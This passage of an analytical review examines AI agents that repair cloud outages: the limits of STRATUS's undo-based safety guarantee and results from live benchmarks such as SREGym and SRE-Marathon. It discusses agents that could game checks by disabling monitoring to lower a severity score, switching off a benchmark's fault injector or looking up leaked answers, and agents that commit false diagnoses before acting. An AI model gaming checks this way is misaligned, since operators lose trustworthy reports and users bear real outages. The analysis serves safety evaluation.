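Chen and colleagues call the scores in the middle of a transaction the "hidden" path. The lock hides them from the other agents, but users still experience the effects. Severity reaches 18 during the node drain and 30 during the bad-image attempt, twice the severity of the outage the agent was trying to end. The rule doesn't limit severity during a transaction, so even a complete crash would be allowed.

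The comparison with databases fails here because a live cluster cannot hide unfinished changes from users the way a database hides a half-finished transfer. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026), which describes another system for repairs by agents, states this limit explicitly. Each action takes effect immediately, so even a reversible action can cause harm before the system reverses it.

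In traces from Alibaba's services, Bindschaedler found that restarting one service affected a median of eight services and as many as 177. Interrupted requests can set off waves of retries that overload healthy services, and restoring the old configuration may not stop those retries immediately.

The harm can also last several minutes. In the undo-stack example, nearly six minutes pass between the first recorded change and the last reversal. Repeated attempts add to the total, a problem that Chen and colleagues do not discuss. STRATUS allows nine retries, or ten attempts in all. If every attempt went like the bad-image repair and kept severity at 30 for three minutes, users would face a total of half an hour at twice the original severity, even though every score between attempts would still be 15.

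One possible remedy, also absent from the paper, is to measure severity after every command and abort the repair if severity exceeds a ceiling. In the four example repairs, a ceiling of 23 would allow the node drain and the upgrade but stop the bad image when severity reached 24. But an operator would have to choose the ceiling without knowing these numbers, and a low ceiling would block some good repairs.

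The commit test also gives an agent no reason to choose a less disruptive method. The upgrade in the example stops every copy of the service before patching it, and severity reaches 22. Kubernetes can instead replace pods gradually, which would probably avoid most of that peak. Both methods could end at a severity of 11, and either would pass the test.

### When the outage changes by itself

The proof treats the system as unchanged while agents only read, because reading changes nothing. But a live system also changes for other reasons, which Chen and colleagues do not discuss. For example, a disk can fill up while the diagnosis agent reads the logs, raising severity from 12 to 20 before any agent issues a write command. The claim that severity never exceeds its starting value would then be false, even though no agent had made a mistake.

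The hotel-booking run contains a likely example. When the agent first listed the pods, nine were not ready. After the first attempt, the health checks listed 12 problems. The only change on the undo stack was the storage definition that did not work, so the agent had probably not caused the increase. Programs that could not reach their databases kept crashing and restarting regardless of what the agent did.

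Changes of this kind can also make the commit test give the wrong result, because comparing scores before and after a repair cannot separate the repair's effect from everything else that happened in the meantime. Suppose a repair lowers severity by 3 while the fault spreads and adds 5. The score rises from 12 to 14, so STRATUS reverses the repair, even though the score would have reached 17 without it. STRATUS can also commit a harmful change. If severity would have dropped from 12 to 6 on its own as traffic fell in the evening, a change that leaves it at 10 still commits.

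The result also depends on how long STRATUS waits before checking a repair. On its second attempt at the hotel-booking failure, the agent created all the missing storage definitions, but when it finished, several databases were still waiting for disks and several services were still crashing. STRATUS waited five minutes before checking, and by then every test request succeeded. Earlier in the run, the benchmark had waited only 15 seconds before checking submitted work, and this repair would probably have failed a check that early. A longer wait gives a sound repair time to work, but it also leaves users exposed to a bad repair for longer.

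The single-writer assumption has a similar gap, because the lock does not stop Kubernetes' own controllers from making changes. One such controller, the autoscaler, adjusts the number of copies to the load. If it adds five copies during a failed repair, restoring the saved deployment could remove them until the autoscaler reacts again.

### Changes that undo cannot reverse

According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, whoever performs the undo can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

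STRATUS's stack can meet these requirements for a wrong port number in a Kubernetes service, but it is less suited to data. It stores Kubernetes objects, and the object that requests a disk does not contain the disk's files. In the hotel-booking run, the agent's new storage definitions set Kubernetes to delete a disk once its request was deleted. If a later repair removed such a request, the undo agent could recreate it from the stack, but the database would come back with an empty disk. This case is hypothetical, and the paper's table of blocked commands does not mention it.

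Restarts are not fully reversible either, because a replacement pod does not have what the old pod held in memory. Bindschaedler's list of repair actions includes no inverse for a restart, only the option of running it again.

Some of an agent's actions affect systems outside the cluster. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) points out that restoring saved files cannot "un-send" a request to another company's server. If an agent has rented a cloud server, it must send another request to shut that server down, which engineers call compensation. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, likewise distinguishes a cancellation message from a true rollback. Customers may have acted on the original message before the cancellation arrived.

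Chen and colleagues' main reply is the policy described earlier, under which STRATUS refuses irreversible commands or turns them into recoverable ones. This is a strong reply for commands that STRATUS recognises as destructive, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not catch them all. Their table of blocked commands lists only namespace deletion under destructive operations. They also concede that perfect undo is still difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems, and that some operations will need compensation.

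Even so, STRATUS does more than most systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents store and manage memory and state, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms that reverse outside effects, such as payments or deletions, were even rarer.

Bindschaedler relies less on undo and more on a short list of permitted actions. Agents can only propose restarts, changes to traffic or capacity, and returns to an earlier configuration. A small trusted program checks each proposal and carries it out. It blocks irreversible actions unless a human operator authorises them separately, and it locks individual services, so unrelated repairs can run at once. In simulation, this design cut the rate of harm caused by agents from 77% to 4%. In experiments on running test applications, the rate was 0%, compared with 90% for agents without these restrictions. Unlike the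 STRATUS experiments, these measured harm directly. However, the agents cannot make a repair that is not on the list until engineers add it.

Exact undo can also erase someone else's later work, as in the earlier example of the wrong port. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had someone else make a later change, and then restored the agent's starting copy, which erased the later change. Merging the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits had to wait for another decision. Similarly, removing a database table that the agent had created returned the database to its earlier state but erased a row that someone had since added. Restoring the file and removing the table both count as successful undo operations under the definition in the STRATUS proof.

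### Damage that the score leaves out

The proof depends on the severity score, which counts only alerts, broken agreements and unhealthy nodes, so data loss that affects none of these does not raise the score. Suppose again that a repair gives a database an empty disk. The database starts, its pods report as healthy, and the website returns empty pages. The alerts clear, the score falls from 12 to 0, and the transaction commits. STRATUS's separate test of user requests could also pass, because it checks for error codes, not missing bookings. This objection follows from the formula, but Chen and colleagues do not raise it.

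In its analysis of ITBench, the paper also warns that without undo, misconfigurations and slowdowns that trigger no immediate alert may build up unnoticed. Undo removes these side effects when an attempt fails, but the changes from a successful attempt stay, including any damage that triggers no alert.

An agent could also lower the score by damaging the monitoring. If it disabled the program that raises the five alerts in the first example, severity would fall from 12 to 7 with no improvement for users. Denying agents write access to monitoring would prevent this. Data loss is harder to guard against. A team could add checks to the score, such as comparing the number of bookings before and after a repair, but it would have to decide in advance which data to count and how much change is normal.

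## Tests on single injected failures

To measure how often agents can end an outage, researchers deliberately break a test system and let an agent try to repair it, a method known as fault injection. In the most thorough of these tests, the best agents repaired about three quarters of the broken systems. They correctly diagnosed the failures less often, and no agent diagnosed certain failures, such as a faulty disk.

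### How a live test works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. In a live benchmark, each task is a running system, and the agent's commands take effect. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, give an example much like the wrong port that STRATUS repaired:

1. Software deploys a small social network on a Kubernetes cluster and sends it artificial user traffic.
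2. A fault injector changes the network port of the service that handles user accounts, and requests begin to fail.
3. The agent investigates. It can query metrics, logs and traces and run kubectl commands.
4. The agent submits a written diagnosis, which the benchmark grades without telling the agent the result.
5. The agent repairs the system and submits again, and a program checks whether the system works.

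An agent that reads saved telemetry can only answer questions about it. In a live system, it can restart a pod, see that the errors continue and try another theory. Scores are lower in live tests. Rootly, which sells incident-management software, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.4% on SRE-skills-bench, a set of questions and answers. Two agents using the same model in SREGym diagnosed and repaired the failure in 55% and 61% of runs.

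### AIOpsLab and ITBench

SREGym follows two live benchmarks from 2025, AIOpsLab and IBM's ITBench. With GPT-4o, STRATUS repaired 9 of 13 systems on AIOpsLab and 9 of 18 on ITBench. The next best agent that Chen and colleagues tested on AIOpsLab repaired 6 of the 13 with the same model, and ITBench's own agent had a success rate of 9.2%. STRATUS depended heavily on its model, and with GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.3 it repaired only 3 of the 13 AIOpsLab systems.

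The ITBench result is weaker than it looks. Clark and colleagues point out that a simple loop that restarts pods could "solve" the eight problems that respond to restarts without fixing anything. This loop would score 44% with no language model, close to STRATUS's 50%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarts may not work on real faults that persist, such as misconfigurations and defective hardware.

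Clark and colleagues found that AIOpsLab often marked correct diagnoses as wrong because it required an agent's answer to match a predefined label, such as the name of a fault type. This may partly explain why STRATUS scored low on diagnosing the misconfigured ports that it repaired.

Most tests in both benchmarks also break just one part of an application in a cluster where little else is unusual, so an agent that finds anything unusual has probably found the fault.

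### Ninety problems in a noisy cluster

SREGym contains 90 problems. Clark and colleagues took 34 of them from the two older benchmarks and wrote 43 with similar failures in other applications or components. The remaining 13 involve kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack.

The applications include an online shop, a hotel-booking site and a railway ticketing system with 40 services. SREGym's 47 basic faults can be combined with the available components in 3,623 ways, and its 90 problems cover 2.5% of these. Many new problems could be built from the untested combinations, although some may not make good ones.

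SREGym's faults are meant to be defects that an agent can find and repair. It changes configurations, deploys buggy code, makes calls to the operating system fail and marks parts of a disk as unreadable. Many earlier tests used chaos-engineering tools, which kill pods or drop network traffic on a schedule, so the only real remedy is to stop the tool.

SREGym can also imitate a busy cluster by adding noise, which consists of small disturbances that clear up without help. Unrelated pods restart, the network slows down, or another program uses up a machine's processor time. In the noisy runs, two disturbances began every five minutes and lasted two minutes each.

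Some problems combine several faults. In one, a scheduling mistake keeps a monitoring service from starting while a wrong port breaks the service that handles user IDs. Users notice only the second fault, so the agent should repair that one first. In other problems, several components fail from a shared cause, and the agent has to trace all the failures to that cause.

### Grading the diagnosis and the repair

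SREGym has a language model check the agent's diagnosis against the true root cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions. Three concern location, such as whether the diagnosis identifies the component where the fault began rather than one that failed as a result. Three concern what went wrong, including details such as an incorrect port number. The last three concern scope, such as whether the diagnosis attributes the failure to unrelated components.

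If $y_q$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{q=1}^{9} y_q$$

and the pass mark is 7/9. A diagnosis that fails all three questions in one group scores 6/9, so it cannot pass.

The pass mark still allows some vague answers. Suppose an agent writes that the user service is misconfigured and unreachable, and lists the right symptoms, but never mentions a port. It would lose the question about the mechanism and the one about details. If it got a yes on everything else, it would pass with exactly 7/9, even though an engineer would have to find out what to change.

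Clark and colleagues had a human expert label 100 diagnoses and compared the labels with the verdicts of their usual grader, Sonnet 4.6. The two agreed on 95. Because two graders who guess will also agree some of the time, the paper reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A chance agreement of about 0.5 gives $\kappa = (0.95 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.90$, where 1 means perfect agreement.

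Two other graders, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, did less well, agreeing with the expert on 85 and 88 diagnoses respectively. They agreed with each other on 97, which Clark and colleagues take as a sign that the checklist matters more than the choice of grader. Their agreement also means that they made mostly the same mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the expert, but it also powered two of the agents it graded, and a model may be lenient towards answers written in its own style.

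Ordinary software checks the repair, with a separate test for each problem. It checks whether the injected fault is gone, users' requests succeed, and the application's processes and the cluster are healthy. For failures that can return after a brief recovery, the test keeps running to detect a relapse. This is much better than checking whether an alert has cleared, but an unnecessary change that leaves every component healthy would presumably pass.

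### Results by agent and model

Clark and colleagues tested STRATUS with two models. They also tested two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each combination of system and model attempted every problem three times in a quiet cluster and three times in a noisy one, for 270 runs in each condition. The table gives success rates in percent, first without noise and then with it.

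| Agent | Model | Diagnosis | Mitigation | Both in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 → 51.5 | 78.5 → 61.1 | 54.8 → 39.6 |
| STRATUS | Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 → 38.1 | 40.4 → 41.9 | 27.4 → 26.7 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 → 62.6 | 75.6 → 76.3 | 60.7 → 53.7 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 63.7 → 61.9 | 53.3 → 45.9 |

Diagnosis rates on SREGym range from 38.1% to 72.6%, and mitigation rates from 40.4% to 78.5%. Replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Kimi K2.5 halved STRATUS's rate of complete success, a much larger difference than the six-point gap between STRATUS and Claude Code when both used the same model. Several members of the SREGym team also worked on STRATUS, but the benchmark doesn't seem to favour it, since Claude Code did better overall.

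In the quiet cluster, Codex took an average of 6.3 minutes to mitigate a failure, Claude Code took 11.7 minutes, and STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 took 12.9 minutes. A run that reached the 30-minute limit counts as 30 minutes, which keeps an agent from looking fast by giving up on hard problems. These times exclude detection, because every agent starts with the information that something is wrong, and they exclude the time a company might spend approving a change.

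Noise lowered every combination's diagnosis rate, by about ten points for the three stronger ones. Mitigation was less affected, except in STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, where it fell by 17 points. STRATUS often ran out of time in the noisy cluster. After a wrong diagnosis, it averaged 3.8 repair attempts without noise but only 1.6 with it, so it benefited much less from being able to undo a repair and try again.

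Clark and colleagues read the agents' records and found that the agents tended to settle on the first suspicious thing they saw, even without noise. In one problem, the injected failure removed a setting that the online shop's front end needed to send requests. Neither STRATUS nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. STRATUS blamed another component's low memory limit, and Claude Code blamed the tracing software.

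Sometimes the agents had the right evidence but chose the wrong explanation. In another problem, a service kept crashing because the database it depended on had an invalid password. Agents noticed that the service could open a network connection to the database but could not use it, which suggests a login problem. They still blamed a shortage of memory. One agent mentioned the password command several times before rejecting it.

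Clark and colleagues write that a human engineer would follow several hypotheses at once until the real cause emerged. That may be true of good engineers at their best, but they did not test any engineers on these problems. Without a human score, it is hard to tell whether 60% is poor or close to what a tired engineer would score late at night.

### Failures the older tests lacked

The agents did far worse on the 13 new kinds of failure. These are the rates at which they both diagnosed and repaired the failure in the quiet cluster:

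| Agent and model | 34 older problems | 43 similar problems | 13 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |

The agents did about as well on the 43 similar problems as on the 34 old ones, so their skill extended beyond the applications in the older benchmarks, but not to unfamiliar kinds of failure.

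Thirteen problems are too few to measure the size of this gap precisely. Each agent attempted each problem three times, for a total of 39 runs, so STRATUS's 17.9% represents seven complete successes. Claude Code succeeded in 11 of 39 runs without noise and 19 of 39 with it. Noise is unlikely to have helped, so this 20-point increase is probably due to chance, and the other figures in that column may be similarly unreliable. Even so, all four combinations did much worse on the new problems, and the records of individual runs show why.

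**A failing disk.** In this problem, a machine's disk occasionally returns errors when programs read files from it. The databases on that machine cannot read files they need to start, so they crash with the message "read: input/output error". STRATUS, Claude Code and Codex each tried the problem three times in the quiet cluster. No diagnosis scored above 0.22 (two yes answers out of nine), and none earned a point for identifying the nature of the fault.

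The agents all attributed the failure to the application. Some suggested that the cache in front of the database was dropping connections, or that too many users had overwhelmed it. Others suggested that the code should have handled the read error better. None considered that the disk might be faulty.

An engineer who saw that message would normally read the machine's kernel log or run a disk health check. Agents that work through kubectl would need an extra step to do this, such as starting a debugging container on the machine, but none suggested it. The mistake matters for repair because a database that restarts on the same machine will read from the same bad disk.

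**A retry storm.** A hotel-booking site receives 3,000 requests a second. When one of its services calls another, it gives up after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. These settings are dangerous, but the site works as long as calls finish quickly. Then something briefly uses up the processors, and calls take longer than 50 milliseconds. Each failed call produces retries, which slow the services further, so more calls fail. In the worst case, 3,000 requests a second produce 3,000 × 30 = 90,000 retries a second. The overload then continues after the original disruption ends, because the retries alone sustain it.

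In SREGym, each problem involving a metastable failure combines a fault in the application, such as in its retry settings, with a limit on resources, such as a cap on processor use. The limit produces no error messages, so an agent will find it only by reading the deployment's configuration.

The agents usually found the fault in the application, because it shows up in the traces, and almost always missed the limit. In one run Codex found the limit but dismissed the application's settings as a side effect. No agent identified both causes in any run. Some agents still restored service by correcting the settings and restarting the services, which cleared the backlog of retries. This repair probably leaves the limit in place, so the system would still be short of capacity at the next surge.

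In a related problem, a bad setting made every program pause constantly to clean up its memory. The agent saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services and concluded that someone had added a network rule that delayed traffic by 150 milliseconds in each direction. There was no such rule, and the agent never checked the memory setting. Engineers mostly use such rules to simulate slow networks in tests, so the agent may have been guessing what a tester would do instead of what goes wrong in a live system.

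### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

Agents often repaired systems they had misdiagnosed. Depending on the agent, the model and the noise, mitigation succeeded in 22% to 62% of runs with a wrong diagnosis, compared with 68% to 89% of runs with a correct one.

In the quiet cluster, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired the system in about 212 of its 270 runs, but its diagnosis was wrong in 64 of those. The proportion was higher for the 13 new kinds of failure, where 16 of its 23 repairs followed a wrong diagnosis, as did 18 of Claude Code's 29.

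This is not necessarily bad, since human responders also restore service before they look for the root cause. But an engineer who does this knows they haven't found the cause yet, whereas the agents had submitted a specific but false explanation before they began their repairs.

Clark and colleagues found that these repairs came about in two ways. Sometimes an agent recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy without understanding the failure. In other runs, the agent saw that the failure persisted, dropped its first theory and tried something else. SREGym grades only the diagnosis an agent submits before the repair, so some of these agents may have understood the failure by the end.

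Retrying is useful, but each attempt can change the live system. In tests without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. It can undo failed attempts, but users still experience their effects. The agent that mistook the shop's missing setting for a low memory limit raised the limit, which did not fix the outage. That change was harmless, but restarting a healthy database because of a similar misdiagnosis might not be.

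A successful repair is poor evidence that the agent understood the failure. If a team lets an agent act alone because its last 20 repairs worked, the agent may only have guessed right on easy faults. But requiring a correct explanation for every repair would rule out many repairs that work. It might be more useful to judge a proposed command by what it would do if the diagnosis were wrong. It would then be reasonable to risk restarting one of three identical web servers on an uncertain diagnosis, but not deleting a storage volume.

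Between 11% and 32% of runs with a correct diagnosis still ended without a repair. Clark and colleagues conclude that diagnosis guides mitigation, because runs with a correct diagnosis ended in a repair more often than other runs. They are probably right, but some problems are easier both to diagnose and to repair, which would produce a gap even if the diagnosis made no difference.

### Ways to game the test

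An agent can also pass a test without doing the work the test is supposed to measure. In AIOpsLab and ITBench, the software that injects faults runs in recognisable pods on the same cluster, so an agent with write access could end the failure by finding the injector and switching it off. SREGym hides its injector from the agents and checks the system itself, so an agent cannot pass just by clearing an alert.

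The answers may also leak because SREGym is open source and each problem's code contains a written description of its root cause. An agent with internet access could look it up, and a later model may have seen it during training. In *Exo*, Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) cut off network access during their SREGym experiment to prevent cheating. This stops an agent from looking up the answer, but it doesn't help if the model was trained on it.

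### Newer models

Most of the evidence on models newer than Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 concerns speed or diagnosis. Exo lets an agent rewrite its own tools and instructions as it works. Krentsel and colleagues ran it on SREGym with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent first worked through 21 incidents and received a grade after each. It then faced 20 new incidents with the same families of faults in different applications.

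During the first stage, the agent built a tool that collects unhealthy pods, odd configuration changes and suspicious log lines in one step. On the 20 new incidents, it took a median of 53 seconds to reach a diagnosis, compared with 81 seconds for a version that could not rewrite itself. The average model cost fell from $0.89 to $0.58 per incident. Krentsel and colleagues describe the two versions as comparably correct, but their summary of results gives success rates only for two other benchmarks. For SREGym, it gives only time, cost and number of steps. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn to investigate familiar faults faster, but it doesn't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol repairs them.

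More models have been tested on ITBench-AA, a version of ITBench that replaces the live cluster with saved records of 59 incidents. The agent searches the records and lists the components it identifies as causes of the failure, but does not repair anything. Under the scoring rule in Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), an answer that misses any true cause scores zero, and one that finds them all scores the share of its listed components that are true causes. If the only cause is a network rule that blocks the shop's front end, an agent scores 1 for naming just that rule, 0.5 for naming it with one wrong component, and 0 for naming only the wrong component.

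When the benchmark launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 46%. By late November, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer flagship, needed the fewest steps of any model but was not in the top three. Models have improved at diagnosis since the spring, but less than they have in some other fields.

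These percentages are averages of partial credit, so they are not comparable with SREGym's success rates. The rule also penalises some reasonable answers. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) explains that an agent loses credit if it names the true cause but also names the chaos-engineering controller that created the fault. From the agent's point of view, that controller did cause the outage, and an engineer running a company's live system would want to know about it.

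Longer investigations did not produce better answers at the launch. GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 steps, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored only 30%. Models that investigated longer tended to add symptoms and test machinery to their answers. Cost was also a poor guide to performance. Opus 4.7 cost $5.38 per incident, while the small open model Gemma 4 31B scored 37% for $0.14.

### What a test cluster leaves out

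SREGym's largest application has 40 services, while companies such as Uber and Netflix run thousands. An agent in a larger system has more places to look, and its repairs can affect more services that it doesn't know about. The traffic is artificial, and the noise is much simpler than in a real cluster. Clark and colleagues note that it lacks, for example, networks that fail only in part and resources that run out slowly. All the problems also run on Kubernetes, so they offer little guidance for older systems that don't.

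The tests also present outages one at a time, and the agent starts each with an explicit task. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, object that on-call work involves overlapping failures and unsorted alerts, and that an agent's mistakes accumulate. In SREGym, an agent's mistakes don't carry over to the next run.

Clark and colleagues regard a high score as necessary but not sufficient for giving an agent access to a live system. One reason is that a few hundred runs cannot rule out rare disasters. SREGym's published results don't count harmful actions separately, but suppose an agent had caused no serious damage in any of its 270 runs. By a standard rule of thumb, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of serious damage would be about 3/270, or one run in 90. At that rate, a team with ten incidents a week could still have nearly six cases of serious damage a year.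 The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real incidents, and repeated attempts at the same 90 problems fit that assumption badly.

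## A test of continuous operation

In SREGym, an agent is told at the start of each run that something is broken. An on-call engineer has to work out from alerts, some of them harmless, whether anything is broken and which alerts belong to the same incident.

Incidents also overlap. Ghosh, Grover and colleagues, in *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems*, describe how one failure can spread to dependent services and create several related incidents. On-call engineers often examine these incidents separately, which slows the response.

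A repair can also damage something else, and many tests do not check for this. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compares a dozen tests of operations agents and does not list AIOpsLab, ITBench or SREGym among those that look for collateral damage. Its own test restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again after a repair. The agent fails if the repair does not hold, changes anything outside the permitted scope, or damages protected data. These checks rule out shortcuts such as emptying a clogged queue. But Incident-Arena still presents one incident at a time.

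SRE-Marathon, which Tian and colleagues released in September 2026, combines unannounced faults, overlap and side effects in a single run. Tian and one co-author also worked on SREGym.

### Sixty faults in an hour

Each run uses one of three applications: an online shop with 20 services, another with 11, or a railway ticketing system with 41. Simulated users send requests throughout. A program called the fault orchestrator injects around 60 faults over an hour, at a rate that rises fourfold, then injects none for 30 minutes. It removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, whatever the agent has done. About six faults are active at once on average, and ten or eleven at the peak.

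The benchmark starts the agent every two minutes and gives it up to 110 seconds. Each time, the agent receives every alert so far and whatever it saved from earlier turns. The agent is not told when a fault begins. The alerts come from 44 fixed rules, such as one that fires when more than 10% of requests fail, and they arrive ungrouped. Between 39% and 76% of alerts, depending on the application, could belong to more than one active fault.

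Tian and colleagues took their mix of faults from *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), a study of severe incidents in a large Microsoft service. The service was Microsoft Teams, according to Satarin's 2023 talk summarising the study under the same title. Buggy code and misconfigurations caused about 40% of the 152 incidents studied.

SRE-Marathon introduces many faults of this kind through changes that look reasonable. One patch adds a price check that reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects valid prices below one dollar. A configuration change forwards traffic to a new port while the receiving service still listens on the old one. Each code patch passes the service's unit tests and goes out through the normal release pipeline. The agent can read the source code, roll back to the previous release, or write and deploy a fix.

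The other faults are direct interventions, such as a wrong image version, a service cut to zero copies or a slow network connection. The orchestrator injects these from a part of the cluster that the agent cannot see. As in other tests that use chaos-engineering tools, an agent may therefore have no real way to fix the slow connection. The paper does not report how many of the sixty faults an agent could have fixed with its tools.

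A policy layer between the agent and the cluster checks what each change would affect, confines changes to the benchmark's own resources and limits how many the agent can make per turn. For every change except a restart, the agent must name an incident it has already reported. The layer blocks and records any attempt to read a secret, delete a namespace or edit the benchmark's rules.

### How the score works

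Each fault is scored in three stages. A fault counts as correlated if the agent puts at least one of its alerts into an incident that the scoring software matches to that fault. Each incident can match only one fault, so an agent gains little by putting every alert into one incident. A fault counts as located if the diagnosis names exactly the right service and the right artifact, such as the faulty setting. It counts as repaired if, before the orchestrator removes the fault, the agent's action ends the symptom and the symptom does not return.

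Number the injected faults from 1 to $N$. For fault $i$, let $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ be 1 if the agent correlated, located and repaired it, and 0 otherwise. The credit for that fault is

$$s_i = \frac{a_i\,(1 + b_i\,(1 + c_i))}{3}$$

Let $d$ be 1 if the agent attempted any forbidden operation during the run, and 0 otherwise. The score for the run is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{100}{N}\left(1 - \frac{d}{2}\right)(s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N)$$

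Suppose a run has ten faults. The agent correlates six, locates four of those six and repairs one of the four. The credits add up to (6 + 4 + 1)/3 = 11/3. Dividing by ten faults gives 11/30, so the score is 36.7. A single attempt to delete a namespace would halve the score to 18.3, even if the policy layer blocked the command.

The formula multiplies each stage's result by those of the earlier stages, so a stage earns credit only if the agent also completed the earlier ones. An agent that restores service without locating the fault gets no credit for the repair, although Google advises human responders to do this. An agent that locates every fault but repairs none would score 66.7. The total is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent ends outages, and the separate repair rate is more useful.

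Ordinary software computes every score from recordings of the run, so no language model judges the answers. However, a correct diagnosis scores zero if it is worded unexpectedly. Clark and colleagues criticised the label matching in AIOpsLab for a similar problem.

### Faults found but not repaired

Tian and colleagues tested ten methods, nine of which use a language model. They ran those nine with two models, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They did not test STRATUS or AOI, so the results do not show how well a team of agents with separate permissions would do.

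The tenth method, Runbook, is a fixed table that maps each alert to one action, such as rolling a service back when errors rise or restarting it when a pod fails. ReAct is a basic agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. In RAG, ordinary software collects telemetry and a single model call turns it into a plan. Keep-agent uses the same model call, but fixed rules in Keep, an open-source alert manager, first group most of the alerts. ORBIT keeps a record of open incidents between turns. OpenSRE is an open-source agent for this work. COCA and OpsMem are diagnosis methods to which Tian and colleagues added a simple way to carry out repairs.

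The table gives percentages for the three stages and the score out of 100, first with Kimi K2.5 and then with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Method | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | 77.5 / 65.6 | 49.1 / 31.3 | 1.7 / 1.7 | 41.3 / 31.3 |
| Runbook (no model) | 65.8 | 36.4 | 2.4 | 33.5 |
| COCA | 57.6 / 63.4 | 1.7 / 25.3 | 2.3 / 1.1 | 19.6 / 28.0 |
| ORBIT | 76.8 / 76.8 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 25.6 / 25.9 |
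| ReAct | 69.4 / 41.9 | 7.9 / 12.5 | 0.6 / 0.0 | 25.4 / 16.3 |
| RAG | 42.6 / 19.9 | 39.8 / 10.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 23.5 / 8.2 |
| OpsMem | 58.7 / 61.3 | 0.6 / 3.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 19.8 / 21.0 |
| Codex | 23.1 / 50.2 | 3.9 / 13.8 | 1.1 / 2.3 | 8.1 / 20.4 |
| Claude Code | 37.9 / 40.7 | 5.0 / 7.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 13.4 / 14.3 |
| OpenSRE | 9.3 / 22.2 | 20.0 / 3.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.7 / 8.3 |

The best score is 41.3, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. Across all the runs, only three of roughly 3,400 faults made it through all three stages, all with Keep-agent (one using Kimi K2.5 and two using GPT-5.6 Luna).

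Runbook, which uses no language model, outscored all but one of the 18 combinations of agent and model. Exact matching may have helped it, since its reports always use the same few labels. Keep-agent and RAG differ only in how they group alerts, so comparing them gives clearer evidence. Letting rules do most of the grouping raised the score from 23.5 to 41.3 with Kimi K2.5 and from 8.2 to 31.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna. ORBIT's score also comes almost entirely from grouping that ordinary code does before the model starts.

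Differences of a few points mean little, because each method ran only once per application with each model. When Tian and colleagues ran ReAct on one of the shops with three different fault schedules, it scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0.

The agents usually acted on the right service but chose a remedy that did not work. With Kimi K2.5, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions targeted a service with an active fault that was never repaired. Fu and colleagues cite a similar result from another benchmark, R2Act, in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. Other agents in SRE-Marathon located faults but never acted on them, as Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 did for 34% of the faults.

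As the faults accumulated, the agents wrote more reports but did not make many more repairs. ReAct with Kimi K2.5 went from 3.9 to 35.5 report calls per turn, while its inspections of the system rose only from 8.9 to 13.8.

In two runs, an agent faced the same kind of fault: a deployment that pointed to a nonexistent image version and needed a rollback. In the first run, the fault hit a shop's checkout service at minute 62, while four other faults were active. Keep-agent rolled the service back at minute 65, and the service had recovered by minute 70, two minutes before the orchestrator removed the fault. In the second run, Claude Code also identified the right service, but it first tried two configuration changes that did not help and a patch that the policy layer rejected. It issued the rollback two minutes before the fault disappeared, too late for the command to take effect.

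### Whether the agents made things worse

SRE-Marathon measures harm in two ways. Intervention risk is the share of an agent's actions that reached outside the services affected by the incident or broke a rule:

$$\text{Risk} = \frac{n_{\text{out}} + n_{\text{forb}}}{n_{\text{exec}} + n_{\text{forb}}}$$

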